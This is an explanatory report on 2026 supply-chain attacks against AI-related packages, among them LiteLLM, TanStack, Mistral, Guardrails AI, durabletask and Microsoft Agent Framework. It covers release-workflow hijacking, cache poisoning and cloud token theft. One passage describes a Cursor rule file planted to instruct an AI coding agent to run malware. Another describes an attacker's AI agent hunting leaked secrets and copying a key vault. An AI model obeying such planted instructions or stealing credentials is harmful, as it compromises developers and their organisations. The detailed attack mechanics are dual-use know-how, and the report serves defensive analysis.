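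The often-quoted 88% also comes from Hnyk's analysis. He identified 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM and found that 88% of them, or about 2,060, had version rules that did not exclude the malicious releases. The figure is therefore the share of these packages that could have brought in a bad release, whether or not they did. Each package counts equally, even if nobody installed it that morning. And when a library accepts a range of versions, the people who install it can still pin all dependencies in their own applications.

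LangWatch, which makes tools for testing agents, used LiteLLM but says in *A note on the LiteLLM vulnerability* (2026) that the attack affected none of its customers, because its lock files record the exact version of every dependency. LiteLLM's official gateway Docker image also took its dependencies from a list of pinned versions, so people who ran it in March did not receive the malware.

LiteLLM warns that agent frameworks, MCP servers and similar tools could have installed the bad releases as an indirect dependency. McMahon's Cursor plugin is a confirmed case. Google's Agent Development Kit, which also uses LiteLLM, is another possible route. Its users were at risk if they ran an installation during those two and a half hours that included LiteLLM and allowed the new version.

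### Exposed organisations and confirmed victims

The largest estimates of the damage appeared in August. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that Hudson Rock, a company that studies stolen credentials, analysed a 153-gigabyte archive from the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. CloudSEK, another security company, estimated that close to 2,500 organisations were exposed.

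These figures are better evidence of theft than download counts because they come from data the attackers took. But a domain can appear in stolen data for several reasons. AWS and Salesforce sell services to other companies, so their addresses could be in a customer's settings even if neither company had installed LiteLLM. An employee's work email address on a personal laptop could also put the employer's domain in the archive. Some large groups own many domains, so a count of domains would be higher than a count of companies. The two estimates are close, but that adds little if both firms worked from the same archive.

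These organisations are therefore described as "exposed", meaning that the stolen data may include credentials for their systems. Establishing a breach would require evidence that a credential still worked and that an intruder used it.

The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, says that the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. The monitor labels the summary as AI-generated, and the summary wrongly says that the malicious code entered LiteLLM through a compromised dependency. The pipeline figure is more than three times the number of downloads that PyPI counted. Internal mirrors, shared container images and data from the group's other attacks could each explain some of the gap. The figure is not a reliable measure of how many builds ran the malware.

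The attackers claimed to have taken data from hundreds of thousands of devices, according to a BleepingComputer report that Slashdot relayed. They had reason to exaggerate, and even an accurate count might include victims of the Trivy attack.

Confirmed victims are far fewer. FutureSearch says the malware ran on one of its machines, did minimal damage and leaked no user data. BerriAI lost control of its package, its chief executive's GitHub account and 70 private repositories. Customers whose settings were in those repositories count only as exposed unless they find that somebody used the information.

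The stolen secrets may also have helped the group publish more malware. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers search developers' machines for publishing tokens and use them to poison more packages. On 27 March, three days after the LiteLLM releases, the attackers published two malicious versions of telnyx, a Python package for a communications service. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces both attacks to the campaign that began with Trivy and had already spread to npm packages and KICS. PyPI also attributes the telnyx releases to the Trivy theft, so the telnyx token need not have come from a LiteLLM user.

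### The second compromise, in October

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the company moved releases to a private repository, replaced the stored PyPI token with trusted publishing, signed its container images, and allowed only an account tied to one office laptop to publish. Attackers still released a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026. This time the company's own pipeline built, signed and published it, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges.

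The cause was again a credential that should no longer have worked. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's analysis. On 27 May, a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental agent platform ended up in one of LiteLLM's public repositories. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the platform and extract a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner.

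With the owner's rights, the attacker ran build workflows that stole the tokens of two engineers. Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that two engineers could start and approve releases between them. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. (The first reports gave a different explanation, in which the tokens came from the logs of an internal LiteLLM server. LiteLLM has since said that some of its early statements were inaccurate or incomplete.)

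The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes, and Wiz put its downloads at about 49,000. LiteLLM's public Docker images also carried the malware, including those tagged "latest" and "main-stable". The official image had protected its users in March because it did not install LiteLLM from PyPI, but in October the attacker controlled the pipeline that built it. Anyone who pulled the image under one of those tags during the attack received the malware.

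## How attackers hijack release workflows and source repositories

By October, LiteLLM had replaced its stored PyPI token with trusted publishing, but its pipeline still published a malicious release. Trusted publishing ties a package to one workflow, so an attacker who controls that workflow can publish. Attackers had exploited this in May 2026 at TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications, and the attack spread to packages for AI developers.

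Like PyPI, the npm registry checks the claims in a job's identity token before it accepts a release. For TanStack, these claims identified the repository (TanStack/router), the workflow file (release.yml) and the main branch, but not the step or program that requested the token. Code that ran during TanStack's tests could use the same token as the publishing step, and npm did not require anyone to review each release. On 11 May, an attacker's code inside the approved workflow published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within about six minutes. Researchers use the name Mini Shai-Hulud for the wave of attacks that followed.

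### How a stranger's pull request reached the release job

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project by copying its repository (the copy is a "fork"), editing the copy and opening a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge the change. GitHub can run automated jobs to test pull requests. With the usual trigger, pull_request, it withholds the project's secrets from code from a fork. Another trigger, pull_request_target, gives the job the project's own token, secrets and access to its cache. This trigger suits tasks such as labelling, which don't run the contributor's code. If the job also fetches and runs that code, the code typically gets all the job's privileges. GitHub (2026) calls this a "pwn request" and names it as the root cause of several supply-chain attacks.

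TanStack had a pull_request_target workflow that built the code in each pull request to measure its size. Tanner Linsley of TanStack reconstructed the attack in a post-mortem, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. The attacker forked the repository on 10 May and renamed the copy to hide it from searches. The attacker gave the malicious commit the invented author name "claude", perhaps to make it look like a coding agent's work. The next morning the attacker opened a pull request titled "WIP: simplify history build". TanStack's ordinary checks required a maintainer's approval, which never came, but the size measurement didn't, so it ran the attacker's code.

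That workflow's author had foreseen part of the danger and meant the job to have read-only permissions. But those permissions don't restrict writes to the build cache, where jobs save downloaded packages so that later jobs can start faster. GitHub uses a separate internal token to save to the cache, and pull_request_target jobs shared TanStack's cache with jobs on the main branch. The attacker's code put altered files where the release workflow would look for them. Two minutes after the job saved the cache, the attacker removed all the changes from the pull request, closed it and deleted the branch.

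Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the poisoned cache and ran the attacker's files. These files read the identity token from the memory of the runner's main process and used it to upload packages directly to npm. The malicious Trivy action had read secrets in much the same way in March. TanStack's own publishing step never ran because the tests had failed. A second merge started another run, so each package received two malicious versions.

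The attacker who compromised the TanStack packages took a GitHub token, according to SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target*, and the release job also had permission to change the repository. TanStack's advisory, in OSV's *Malware in @tanstack/\* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026), confirms that the attacker did not need to steal an npm token or edit the release workflow.

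The malicious packages had valid provenance records, which are signed statements of which repository, commit and workflow produced a package. Security Affairs' *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* reports that the malware generated records at Level 3 of SLSA, a framework that grades how well a build protects these records. The packages came from a run of the genuine release workflow, so the signature was no reason for suspicion. A provenance record can't establish that the maintainers intended the release or that the code is safe.

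TanStack learned of the attack when an outside researcher reported it publicly at about 19:50 UTC, half an hour after the first uploads. Linsley's post-mortem attributes the quick discovery partly to luck, because the malware broke the tests and made the attack conspicuous. A more careful attacker could have avoided breaking the tests and published unnoticed for hours longer.

Removing the packages also took time because npm does not let owners delete a version if other packages depend on it. TanStack could mark the malicious versions as deprecated, but people could still install them until npm's staff removed the files. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack has since dropped the pull_request_target trigger, disabled its build caches and pinned the actions in its workflows to exact commits.

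### From TanStack to Mistral AI and Guardrails AI

The TanStack malware ran when someone installed an infected package. According to OSV, it collected cloud credentials, GitHub and npm tokens and SSH keys, then sent them out through the encrypted network of Session, a messaging app. It also looked up the other npm packages that the victim maintained and republished them with the same malicious code. This made it a worm, a program that spreads without further help from its author.

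LiteLLM, which was not affected, reported that the wave hit more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) gave an early count of at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions across both registries, including 65 packages from the automation company UiPath. NewMaxx warned that the numbers were still changing and depended on who was counting. They also depend on whether later attacks are treated as part of the wave. Ashish Kurmi of StepSecurity links the same attackers to a later batch of 639 malicious versions in 323 npm packages, most of it connected with AntV, a set of charting libraries.

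Attackers compromised three npm packages and one PyPI package that programmers use to call models from Mistral AI, a French developer. In its advisory, Mistral (2026) says that the worm published the compromised versions and that the investigation found an affected developer device, but no impact on its infrastructure. The npm versions did no harm because their code referred to a file that didn't exist. But when imported on Linux, the Python release, mistralai 2.4.6, downloaded a program that searched for credentials. The release was available on PyPI for about three hours on 12 May.

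Mistral's Python project already used trusted publishing. But GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) notes that version 2.4.6 had no matching tag, commit or workflow run, so the upload had bypassed the normal process. PyPI must have accepted some other credential, perhaps an old publishing token or a maintainer's login, but Mistral's advisory doesn't identify it. Projects that adopt trusted publishing also need to revoke their remaining tokens, because a thief can still use them.

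Guardrails AI makes a Python framework that checks the output of language models against a developer's rules. At about 18:00 Pacific time on 11 May, about six hours after the TanStack uploads, an attacker published a malicious version of the framework, 0.10.1. Its code ran when a program imported the package, and downloaded a second program with the same file name as the one in Mistral's case.

According to the project's account, as summarised in Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, an attacker stole an employee's GitHub token and used it to start workflows in several of the company's repositories. Those runs exposed deployment secrets, which the attacker used to publish the package. The summary does not explain how the attacker got the token, so the TanStack worm is a plausible but unconfirmed source.

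Researchers found the malicious Guardrails AI release within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project. The company's advisory, in CIRCL's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026), reports no evidence that user data was exfiltrated through its systems. The company still announced that it would invalidate every API key for two of its services, including the keys of customers who had never installed the malicious version.

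### Two employee devices at OpenAI

The attacks also reached companies that only used TanStack. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes malware on two employees' devices. OpenAI found that the attacker had accessed some of the internal source repositories these employees could open and had taken "limited credential material" from them. It found no evidence that the attacker had accessed user data or production systems, or changed its software. Customers' passwords and API keys were unaffected.

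The affected repositories held certificates for signing OpenAI's apps on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. Operating systems use the signature to check who made an app, so someone with a certificate could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had done this, but because two devices had been infected, it replaced the certificates and told all users of its Mac apps to update them by 12 June.

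After an earlier incident involving the JavaScript library Axios, OpenAI had already begun configuring package installers to refuse very new releases. The two devices had not yet received these settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. That claim is credible because outsiders had identified the malicious TanStack versions within the hour.

OpenAI's findings come from its own investigation, for which it also hired an outside forensics firm. Grafana Labs, a monitoring software company that was also a victim, gives a similar account in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). It says the intrusion stayed within its GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

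### A stolen token at Microsoft

On 19 May attackers published three malicious versions of durabletask, a Python package from Microsoft for running long, multi-step processes. The package had more than 400,000 downloads a month. The project still used a long-lived PyPI token, so the attackers did not need to run anything in the release workflow.

SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* found no version tags for the three releases, and the publishing workflow had not run that day. The attackers had built the packages elsewhere and uploaded them directly. Kurmi links the attack to TeamPCP, which was behind the March attack on LiteLLM and probably uploaded those releases the same way. The first durabletask version appeared at 16:19 UTC and the third 35 minutes later. Microsoft confirmed at 18:04 that it had withdrawn the releases.

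The token was stored as a secret on GitHub, and the workflows for releases, development builds and experiments all used it. The experimental workflow ran on every push to any branch except the main one, and a developer had turned off its requirement to pass the tests first. Each additional workflow with access to a token gives attackers another place to steal it. Attackers had targeted such tokens before. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) describes how they altered workflows in many repositories to send the tokens to outside servers. PyPI revoked the affected tokens, apparently before anyone had used them on PyPI.

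The attackers probably had some access to the GitHub repository, although SafeDep concluded that they had not breached it. Wiz's *durabletask* reports that they used a compromised user account to target the repository between 15:08 and 15:16, about an hour before the first upload. Snyk's *Embedded Malicious Code Affecting durabletask package* (2026) says that the attackers appear to have extracted the repository's secrets through a GitHub account and found the PyPI token among them. GitHub doesn't display the value of a stored secret, so they would normally need a workflow run to extract it, but SafeDep saw only scheduled bots that day. The attackers may have deleted the record of their run or found the token somewhere else. The published source code remained clean.

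SafeDep and StepSecurity both fault the project for not using trusted publishing, which would have removed the reason to keep a PyPI token in three workflows. But Mistral's case shows that an attacker can still bypass the approved workflow if another credential works. An attacker who compromised an account with enough rights could also have started an official release, as one did at LiteLLM in October. GitHub would then have recorded a workflow run and a tag, which investigators could trace to the account.

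### How AsyncAPI's website preview exposed secrets

At TanStack, the attacker used a pull request to plant files for a later job. An attacker can also use a pull request to steal secrets immediately, if the job that processes it has access to them. Microsoft (2026) describes such a case at AsyncAPI, an open-source project that maintains a standard for describing message-based software and publishes tools on npm.

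AsyncAPI's workflow for previewing website changes used pull_request_target and fetched the contributor's version of the files. An attacker submitted a page in MDX, a document format that can contain program code. Processing the page meant running that code, which was written to download more code from a public text-sharing site and execute it.

According to Microsoft, the attacker's code could have reached the job's GitHub token, which had broad permissions, and the repository secrets used by other steps in the job. It could also have reached the login details that GitHub's standard checkout action, which fetches the files, leaves in the local Git settings by default until the job ends. None of these would have been available if the preview had run with the contributor's own limited rights.

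The public workflow log shows that the workflow processed the malicious commit, but not whether the download worked or whether the attacker obtained a credential. Later records show pushes made from the project's automation account, asyncapi-bot, so the attacker most likely took the bot's credential during the preview job. A project that keeps only this kind of workflow log may never learn exactly which secret it lost.

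The same weakness had given attackers their first access to Trivy in February, according to *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026). In April, an attacker needed only a comment, not a pull request, to get into elementary-data. The project had a workflow that inserted the text of comments into a command. The attacker used a two-day-old GitHub account to post a comment worded so that part of it ran as a separate command. Nobody had restricted the workflow's permissions, so the attacker's code received a token that could change the repository.

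In response to this kind of attack, GitHub changed its checkout action on 18 June so that the newest version refuses the common forms of the unsafe pattern unless a project opts out. GitHub planned to extend this to older supported versions on 16 July, one day after Microsoft published its analysis of AsyncAPI, so projects on older versions lacked this protection at the time of the attack. On 26 June, according to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*, GitHub also stopped pull_request_target jobs from writing to the main branch's cache. That closed the direct path used at TanStack, but it would not have protected AsyncAPI's secrets, because the preview job already had them.

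### Files that run when a developer opens a project

Attackers can also put malware in a source repository and wait for developers to open it. On 5 June they did this to another Microsoft repository, Azure/durabletask, which belongs to the same software family as the Python package compromised in May but is a separate repository. Kurmi (2026), in *Microsoft's durabletask PyPI Package Compromised in Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the malicious commit came from the contributor account whose credentials the attackers had used in May. Either Microsoft had not replaced all of that person's credentials, or the attackers had stolen new ones. Kurmi attributes the June attack to a worm called Miasma.

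The commit's message described a routine code change and included an instruction to skip the automatic checks, which the attacker at TanStack had also used. The commit added five files without changing any existing code. One file contained the malware, a 4.6-megabyte program that collects credentials, and the other four were settings files for AI coding tools.

Coding tools read settings from the project folder so that a team can share the same setup. For Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, the added settings contained a command that started the malware when a session began. For the editor VS Code, a task started it when the developer opened the folder. None of these three methods required a language model to make a decision.

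The file for Cursor instead contained a rule, which is a standing instruction for Cursor's AI agent, to run the malware. This is a form of prompt injection, so it worked only if the agent complied. The other files did not depend on an agent's compliance, which may be why the attackers did not rely on the rule alone.

A developer who downloaded the repository just to read it could trigger the malware by opening it in one of the four tools, without installing a package or running the project's code. Pinning dependencies would not have helped, because the malicious files were part of the project itself.

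GitHub blocked Azure/durabletask the same day. StepSecurity counted 73 disabled repositories, including core parts of Azure Functions, Microsoft's service for running small programs in the cloud. Kurmi says only that the worm had infected "several" Microsoft and Azure repositories, so GitHub may have disabled others as a precaution. One of the 73 contained an action that customers use to deploy their programs to Azure Functions. Workflows that fetch an action from a disabled repository can't run, so disabling this one probably interrupted some customers' deployments.

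### What each route requires and what traces it leaves

The attacks differ most in what the attacker must obtain beforehand. The pull request attacks required only a GitHub account and a project with an unsafe workflow, while all the others required somebody's credential.

| Route | What the attacker needs first | Trace | Would provenance records reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct upload (LiteLLM in March, durabletask in May) | A publishing token | A release with no matching tag or workflow run | Only if earlier releases had records, so that a missing one stands out |
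| Code inside the release workflow (TanStack) | A way to get files into the release job, such as a shared cache | The pull request, the cache entry and uploads during failed runs | No, because the record is valid |
| Misuse of a developer's GitHub access (Guardrails AI, LiteLLM in October) | A developer's GitHub token | Workflow runs that no team member meant to start | Not if the official pipeline publishes the release |
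| Pull request in a job with secrets (AsyncAPI) | A GitHub account | The pull request and the job's log | Not the theft itself; a later release may have a valid record or none |
| Malicious commit (Azure/durabletask in June) | An account that can change the repository | The commit in the project's history | No, because there is no package release to check |

Provenance would not have helped durabletask's users in May, because no earlier release had a provenance record and so the malicious versions looked no different. Users could still have compared PyPI's list of releases with the tags on GitHub, and Kurmi recommends monitoring for mismatches between the two. The same comparison would have exposed the malicious mistralai release and the two LiteLLM releases in March.

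In the TanStack attack, npm recorded packages arriving from two workflow runs even though GitHub's records show the publishing step was skipped in both. Linsley's post-mortem proposes a check for uploads from unexpected steps. The identity token does not name the step, so this check would need information from the build system that npm did not use in May.

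## What the poisoned Microsoft Agent Framework releases took and requested

On 17 November 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of Microsoft Agent Framework's Python package. Once again, PyPI listed a release that had no matching tag on GitHub. The code copied stored secrets, as the LiteLLM malware did in March. It also tried to obtain new credentials from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from two build systems, Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions.

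### Two uploads in 33 minutes

The last clean version, 1.26.0, had been on PyPI for five days when the attacker uploaded 1.26.1 at 20:35 UTC. Endor Labs detected each malicious version within three minutes of publication, according to its *agent-framework compromised*. PyPI quarantined 1.26.1 after 31 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. Two minutes later, at 21:08, the attacker uploaded 1.26.2, which PyPI removed after about eight minutes.

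Those intervals put the end of the attack at about 21:16. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* gives roughly 21:20, and Read says only that neither version was available as of 21:30. The times are compatible, since 21:20 is approximate and 21:30 may be when somebody checked. Endor Labs also confirms the order of events, reporting that by 21:13 version 1.26.1 had disappeared and 1.26.2 was the newest release available.

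The second upload shows that the attacker could still publish after the first clean-up. Removing a release stops people from downloading it, but stopping further uploads also requires revoking the credential behind them, as PyPI did after the token thefts of 2025, or blocking the project from accepting new files. In November, either nobody had revoked the attacker's credential by 21:08 or the attacker had a second one.

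Accounts of the first clean-up differ. StepSecurity told Help Net Security that PyPI had already quarantined 1.26.1 when the second version arrived. According to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked*, OX Security, another company that analysed the malware, describes a return to the clean 1.26.0. In both accounts, the project remained open to uploads. IT-Administrator reports that PyPI later quarantined the publisher too, but its sources at the research group OpenSourceMalware still assumed that the attacker could publish. No further malicious release seems to have followed. On 22 November, PyPI's release history again showed 1.26.0 as the newest version.

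In version 1.26.2, the attacker moved the startup hook into new files, restored a file that 1.26.1 had altered, and added a request for GitHub identity tokens. Two minutes is very little time to make these changes, so the attacker had probably started on 1.26.2 while the first version was still available, or had prepared both in advance. ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales* instead takes the new file names as a sign that the attacker was adjusting tactics in real time. Searching a machine only for the file names used in 1.26.1 will miss the second version, as Read warns.

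### Signs of a direct upload

Read gives several reasons to think that 1.26.1 bypassed Microsoft's normal release process. The GitHub repository had no tag or release for that version, and its main branch did not contain the malicious code. Microsoft also normally publishes both a wheel and a source archive on PyPI, but 1.26.1 came only as a wheel.

The version numbers did not match either. The agent-framework package is a meta-package, which mainly makes pip install other packages. Most of the framework is in agent-framework-core, which Microsoft normally releases under the same version number. There was no core 1.26.1, and the malicious release still required core 1.26.0. Users therefore received the genuine framework and their programs continued to work, which helped the attacker.

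These signs indicate how the attacker made and uploaded the release, but not which credential PyPI accepted. A stolen publishing token would leave the same traces as a maintainer's stolen PyPI login. Code inside an official workflow could also upload a package built elsewhere, as happened at TanStack. The workflow history might show which credential the attacker used, but outsiders can't examine it because Microsoft made the repository private during its investigation.

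### What Microsoft has said

Microsoft told The Register that it had "made some repositories private" while it investigated "malicious content", according to KBY Technologies. In the longer Bulgarian translation in 24 Chasa's *Китайски хакери удариха хранилище на Microsoft чрез AI агенти*, a spokesperson adds that Microsoft's priority is to protect customers and the wider ecosystem, and that the company will take further measures if necessary.

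By 22 November Microsoft had not explained how the attacker gained the ability to publish. ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that the repository was still closed at the end of the month and that Microsoft could not say when it would reopen. Microsoft has advised anyone who installed a malicious version to rebuild the environment and replace its credentials.

The Register suggested that someone had broken into an administrator account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation. KBY Technologies describes this as the outlet's own reading, which nobody else has confirmed, but 24 Chasa repeats it as fact. This is possible, because an administrator could change a workflow to reveal a stored PyPI token. But a PyPI credential obtained another way would have been enough for the upload, and all the published evidence can be explained without a compromised GitHub administrator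 account.

Two other suggested connections are just as uncertain. Microsoft's repository for ONNX Runtime, a tool that runs AI models faster, was offline at the same time, but neither Microsoft nor the researchers have linked the outage to the malware. Read mentions the theft of durabletask's PyPI token in May but says Wiz has not linked that theft to this attack. The Chinese hackers in 24 Chasa's headline belong to a separate story about a university server. GitHub's advisory does not attribute the attack to any known campaign, according to ENTER.CO.

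### What the malware collected

When Python started, the hook launched the malware as a separate background process, which could continue after the user's program ended. The attacker named the malware's parts to look like telemetry, the usage data that software sends to its maker. The malware set a marker so that it would not start again in child processes. LiteLLM 1.82.8 had no effective check against this, so it filled the memory of the machines it ran on. Security companies found the November malware, which did not have that fault, by examining the package.

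It first searched the environment variables for names containing certain words. Read's list includes general terms such as TOKEN, SECRET, PASSWORD and KEY, and the names of services such as AZURE, AWS, GITHUB and OPENAI. The malware also looked for AGENT, BUILD and SYSTEM, which begin the names of many Azure DevOps variables. In Azure DevOps, an "agent" is the program that runs jobs, not an AI agent.

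A search by name would find OPENAI_API_KEY, but also many harmless build settings. It might miss a database address stored as DATABASE_URL, which contains none of the words that Read gives as examples, though the malware could still have found that address in a .env file. The malware also searched up to 300 other processes through a Linux system directory that Windows and macOS don't have, so that step was most useful on servers and build runners.

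The malware then copied up to 60 credential files, a limit the attacker raised to 80 in version 1.26.2. These included the saved Azure login and the settings files for npm, pip, Git and Docker, which often contain passwords or tokens. It also looked for Hugging Face tokens and the file that a self-hosted Azure DevOps runner uses to identify itself to the service. The folders it searched included /app and /workspace, where containers often keep a program's files.

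Some of the data would have helped the attacker sort the results. The malware recorded the computer's name, the user's name and the current folder, according to ENTER.CO's summary of the GitHub advisory. On Azure machines it also requested the instance metadata, which describes the machine and includes the account it belongs to.

Unlike the LiteLLM malware, the malware in the poisoned Microsoft Agent Framework releases left no backdoor and did not download further programs. It stayed active only while its files were in the Python environment, according to IT-Administrator. Endor Labs says the attacker wrote it mainly for automated build systems, although it could also steal from developers' laptops.

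The malware sent everything in a single request to webhook.site, a public service where programmers inspect test requests. 24 Chasa says the malware encrypted the data, but Read describes only compression and encoding, which anyone can reverse. HTTPS protected the request in transit, but anyone who could open the inbox could read the stolen secrets. A company that decrypts and records its own outgoing traffic could therefore work out exactly which secrets it lost, which LiteLLM's users could not do in March.

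### New tokens through a managed identity

Code on a machine with a managed identity can request an access token from the local address by naming the service the token is for. Azure identifies the machine but doesn't check which Python package made the request, so the malware could request tokens in the same way as the application. Azure's App Service, which hosts web applications, has a similar local address, and the malware tried both.

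The malware requested tokens for 12 resources because each token is valid for only one service. The resources included Key Vault, where companies store secrets, Container Registry, which holds container images, and Azure's file storage, AI and search services. A token for Azure Resource Manager could let the attacker create, change or delete parts of the cloud account. Microsoft Graph gives access to user directories and other company data.

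The request is useful to an attacker only if the machine has an identity with a suitable role. An identity without roles may still receive a token, but the services will reject its requests.

If the shop's customer-support service fetched its model keys from a key vault through its managed identity, a thief who copied only the service's settings would not get the keys. Malicious code inside the service could still request a Key Vault token and fetch the keys, because the service itself needs that access.

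GitHub and Microsoft own the machines behind their hosted runners, so these machines normally have no managed identity from the customer's account. The requests for managed-identity tokens therefore mainly threatened deployed services and the runners that companies operate themselves on Azure. Endor Labs had found that the durabletask malware was already collecting these tokens in May.

### From an identity token to cloud access

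A job on a hosted runner can obtain cloud access with an identity token instead. The process resembles trusted publishing, but a cloud login service takes the place of the package registry. In Azure, that service is Microsoft Entra ID, and the exchange works as follows:

1. The job asks its build system for an identity token and names the service that will receive it, known as the token's audience.
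2. The build system signs a token that identifies the job, for example by its repository and branch.
3. The job sends the token to Entra, together with the ID of the application whose access it wants to use.
4. Entra checks the signature and compares the token with the application's federated credential, a rule in which the company has recorded which jobs to trust.
5. If they match, Entra returns an access token that carries the application's roles.

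The malware tried only to request an identity token and sent the result to the attacker, who would have had to make the exchange and would have needed the application's ID to do it. Companies don't treat this ID as a secret, and a job often has it in an environment variable with AZURE in the name, so the malware would probably have collected it too.

Only version 1.26.2 made this request. On GitHub Actions, the job needs the "id-token: write" permission, and the company must have created a federated credential that trusts the workflow and given the application useful roles. A token from an ordinary test job will not match a federated credential that accepts only jobs from a protected release environment.

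In Azure DevOps, code requests an identity token using the job's access token and the address that handles such requests. A script can normally read the access token only if the pipeline's author explicitly passes it to the step that runs the script. The pipeline also needs permission to use a service connection (a saved link to a cloud account), and Entra must trust that connection. Aikido lists the access token and the pipeline's service connections among the things a compromised job exposes.

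The audience of a stolen identity token limits what a thief can do with it. Version 1.26.2 requested one GitHub token for Azure's token exchange and another for Azure Resource Manager. The second was probably of little use, because Resource Manager requires an access token from Entra and would not accept GitHub's token directly. Neither token would have let the attacker publish a package through trusted publishing, since PyPI rejects identity tokens with the wrong audience. To publish one, the attacker would have needed to request a separate token for PyPI or use a stored publishing token.

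The attacker also had little time to use a GitHub identity token, which typically expires within minutes. Because webhook.site only stored what it received, the attacker or a program had to watch the inbox and exchange each token quickly. The managed-identity tokens were easier to use because they were already access tokens and were valid for longer.

OpenSourceMalware's researchers point out that short-lived tokens are still worth stealing if the thief uses them at once. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes a separate intrusion in which an AI agent took five minutes to search public GitHub, find a leaked Azure secret and begin copying data from a key vault. When some requests failed because they named the wrong version of the interface, the agent corrected them in about 28 seconds. The case shows how quickly an attacker can act, but the secret was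 a stored one, so it is not evidence that anyone used a token stolen in November.

### Why replacing stored keys is not enough

Eric Paulsen of Coder told Help Net Security that a build system able to request new cloud tokens "is itself a credential". If a company replaces a stolen password, the thief's copy stops working. Managed identities and federated credentials have no password to replace, so code running in the right place can request another token even after the company has changed every key it stores.

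The comparison is limited because an attacker can request tokens only from inside the job or machine, whereas a stolen password may work from anywhere for years.

StepSecurity warns that replacing stored secrets does not cancel access tokens already issued to the attacker. An access token is a signed statement with an expiry time. The service that receives it checks the signature and the time, but not whether the company has since changed its other secrets. An Entra access token usually lasts about an hour, and one for a managed identity can last up to a day.

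A thief can normally use such a token from another computer. NHIMG, a publisher on the security of machine credentials, says stolen credentials remain usable unless the service ties them to a specific client or network address, or requires proof that the sender holds a matching private key. A company may be able to cut off a token before it expires by removing the identity's roles, because many Azure services check roles when a request arrives. StepSecurity recommends that affected teams review role assignments and federated credentials.

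The damage can also outlast the token. A thief with a Key Vault token could copy passwords within an hour that remain valid for months. The thief could also change the cloud account to make returning easier, given enough rights in Resource Manager.

The type of machine determines how long the malware can keep requesting tokens. Microsoft (2026) says that each job on its hosted Azure Pipelines runners gets a new virtual machine, which the service discards afterwards. Discarding the machine removes the malware but doesn't recover the tokens it has already sent. On a laptop or a permanent runner, the malware runs again whenever Python starts in the affected environment, so it can also collect the replacement keys. JFrog, a software supply-chain company, found that even uninstalling the package with pip starts Python and so runs the malware again, according to KBY Technologies.

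### Which requests may have succeeded

StepSecurity cautions that the code only attempted to obtain tokens, and that nobody has confirmed that a cloud service or build system issued one. The evidence differs between the three kinds of request:

| Request | What the code needed | What the attacker needed for cloud access | Evidence on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed identity, both releases | A machine or service with an identity attached | Useful roles for that identity | No confirmed token |
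| Azure DevOps identity token, both releases | The job's access token and the request address | A service connection that Entra trusts, and useful roles | JFrog reportedly found that the request would fail |
| GitHub identity token, 1.26.2 only | The "id-token: write" permission | A federated credential that trusts the workflow, and useful roles | No confirmed token |

The claim about Azure DevOps comes from JFrog, through a Cloud Security Alliance research note that KBY Technologies summarises. JFrog found that the malware's request was malformed and would have failed. If so, it probably failed in both releases, because Read lists no fix for it among the changes in 1.26.2. But the malware could still steal the pipeline's own access token if a build step had it in an environment variable. That token can give access to source code and other parts of the Azure DevOps project while the job runs.

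There is no similar reason to think that the other requests failed. The lack of confirmed tokens is weak evidence of failure, because the results would be in the attacker's inbox and the victims' logs, which outside researchers can't see. An affected company can check whether one of its applications or identities signed in from an unfamiliar address after 20:35 UTC.

### Installs, submissions and victims

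News reports often cited the package's roughly 190,000 to 200,000 monthly downloads. That figure covers every version, and Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves* (2026) and IT-Administrator point out that it does not show how many people installed the malicious versions. TechRadar's statement that hundreds of thousands of developers rely on the package daily goes far beyond what the figure supports.

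Read puts the normal download rate at about 41,000 a week, or just over four a minute. The malicious releases were available for about 39 minutes in total, 31 for the first and eight for the second. At the normal rate, they would have been downloaded roughly 160 times.

TechRadar gives a similar figure of around 150 downloads, based on 6,900 a day. But at that rate, 150 downloads would cover only the first release's 31 minutes, and both releases together would total about 190. Aikido's longer window of 45 minutes would raise the total to about 215.

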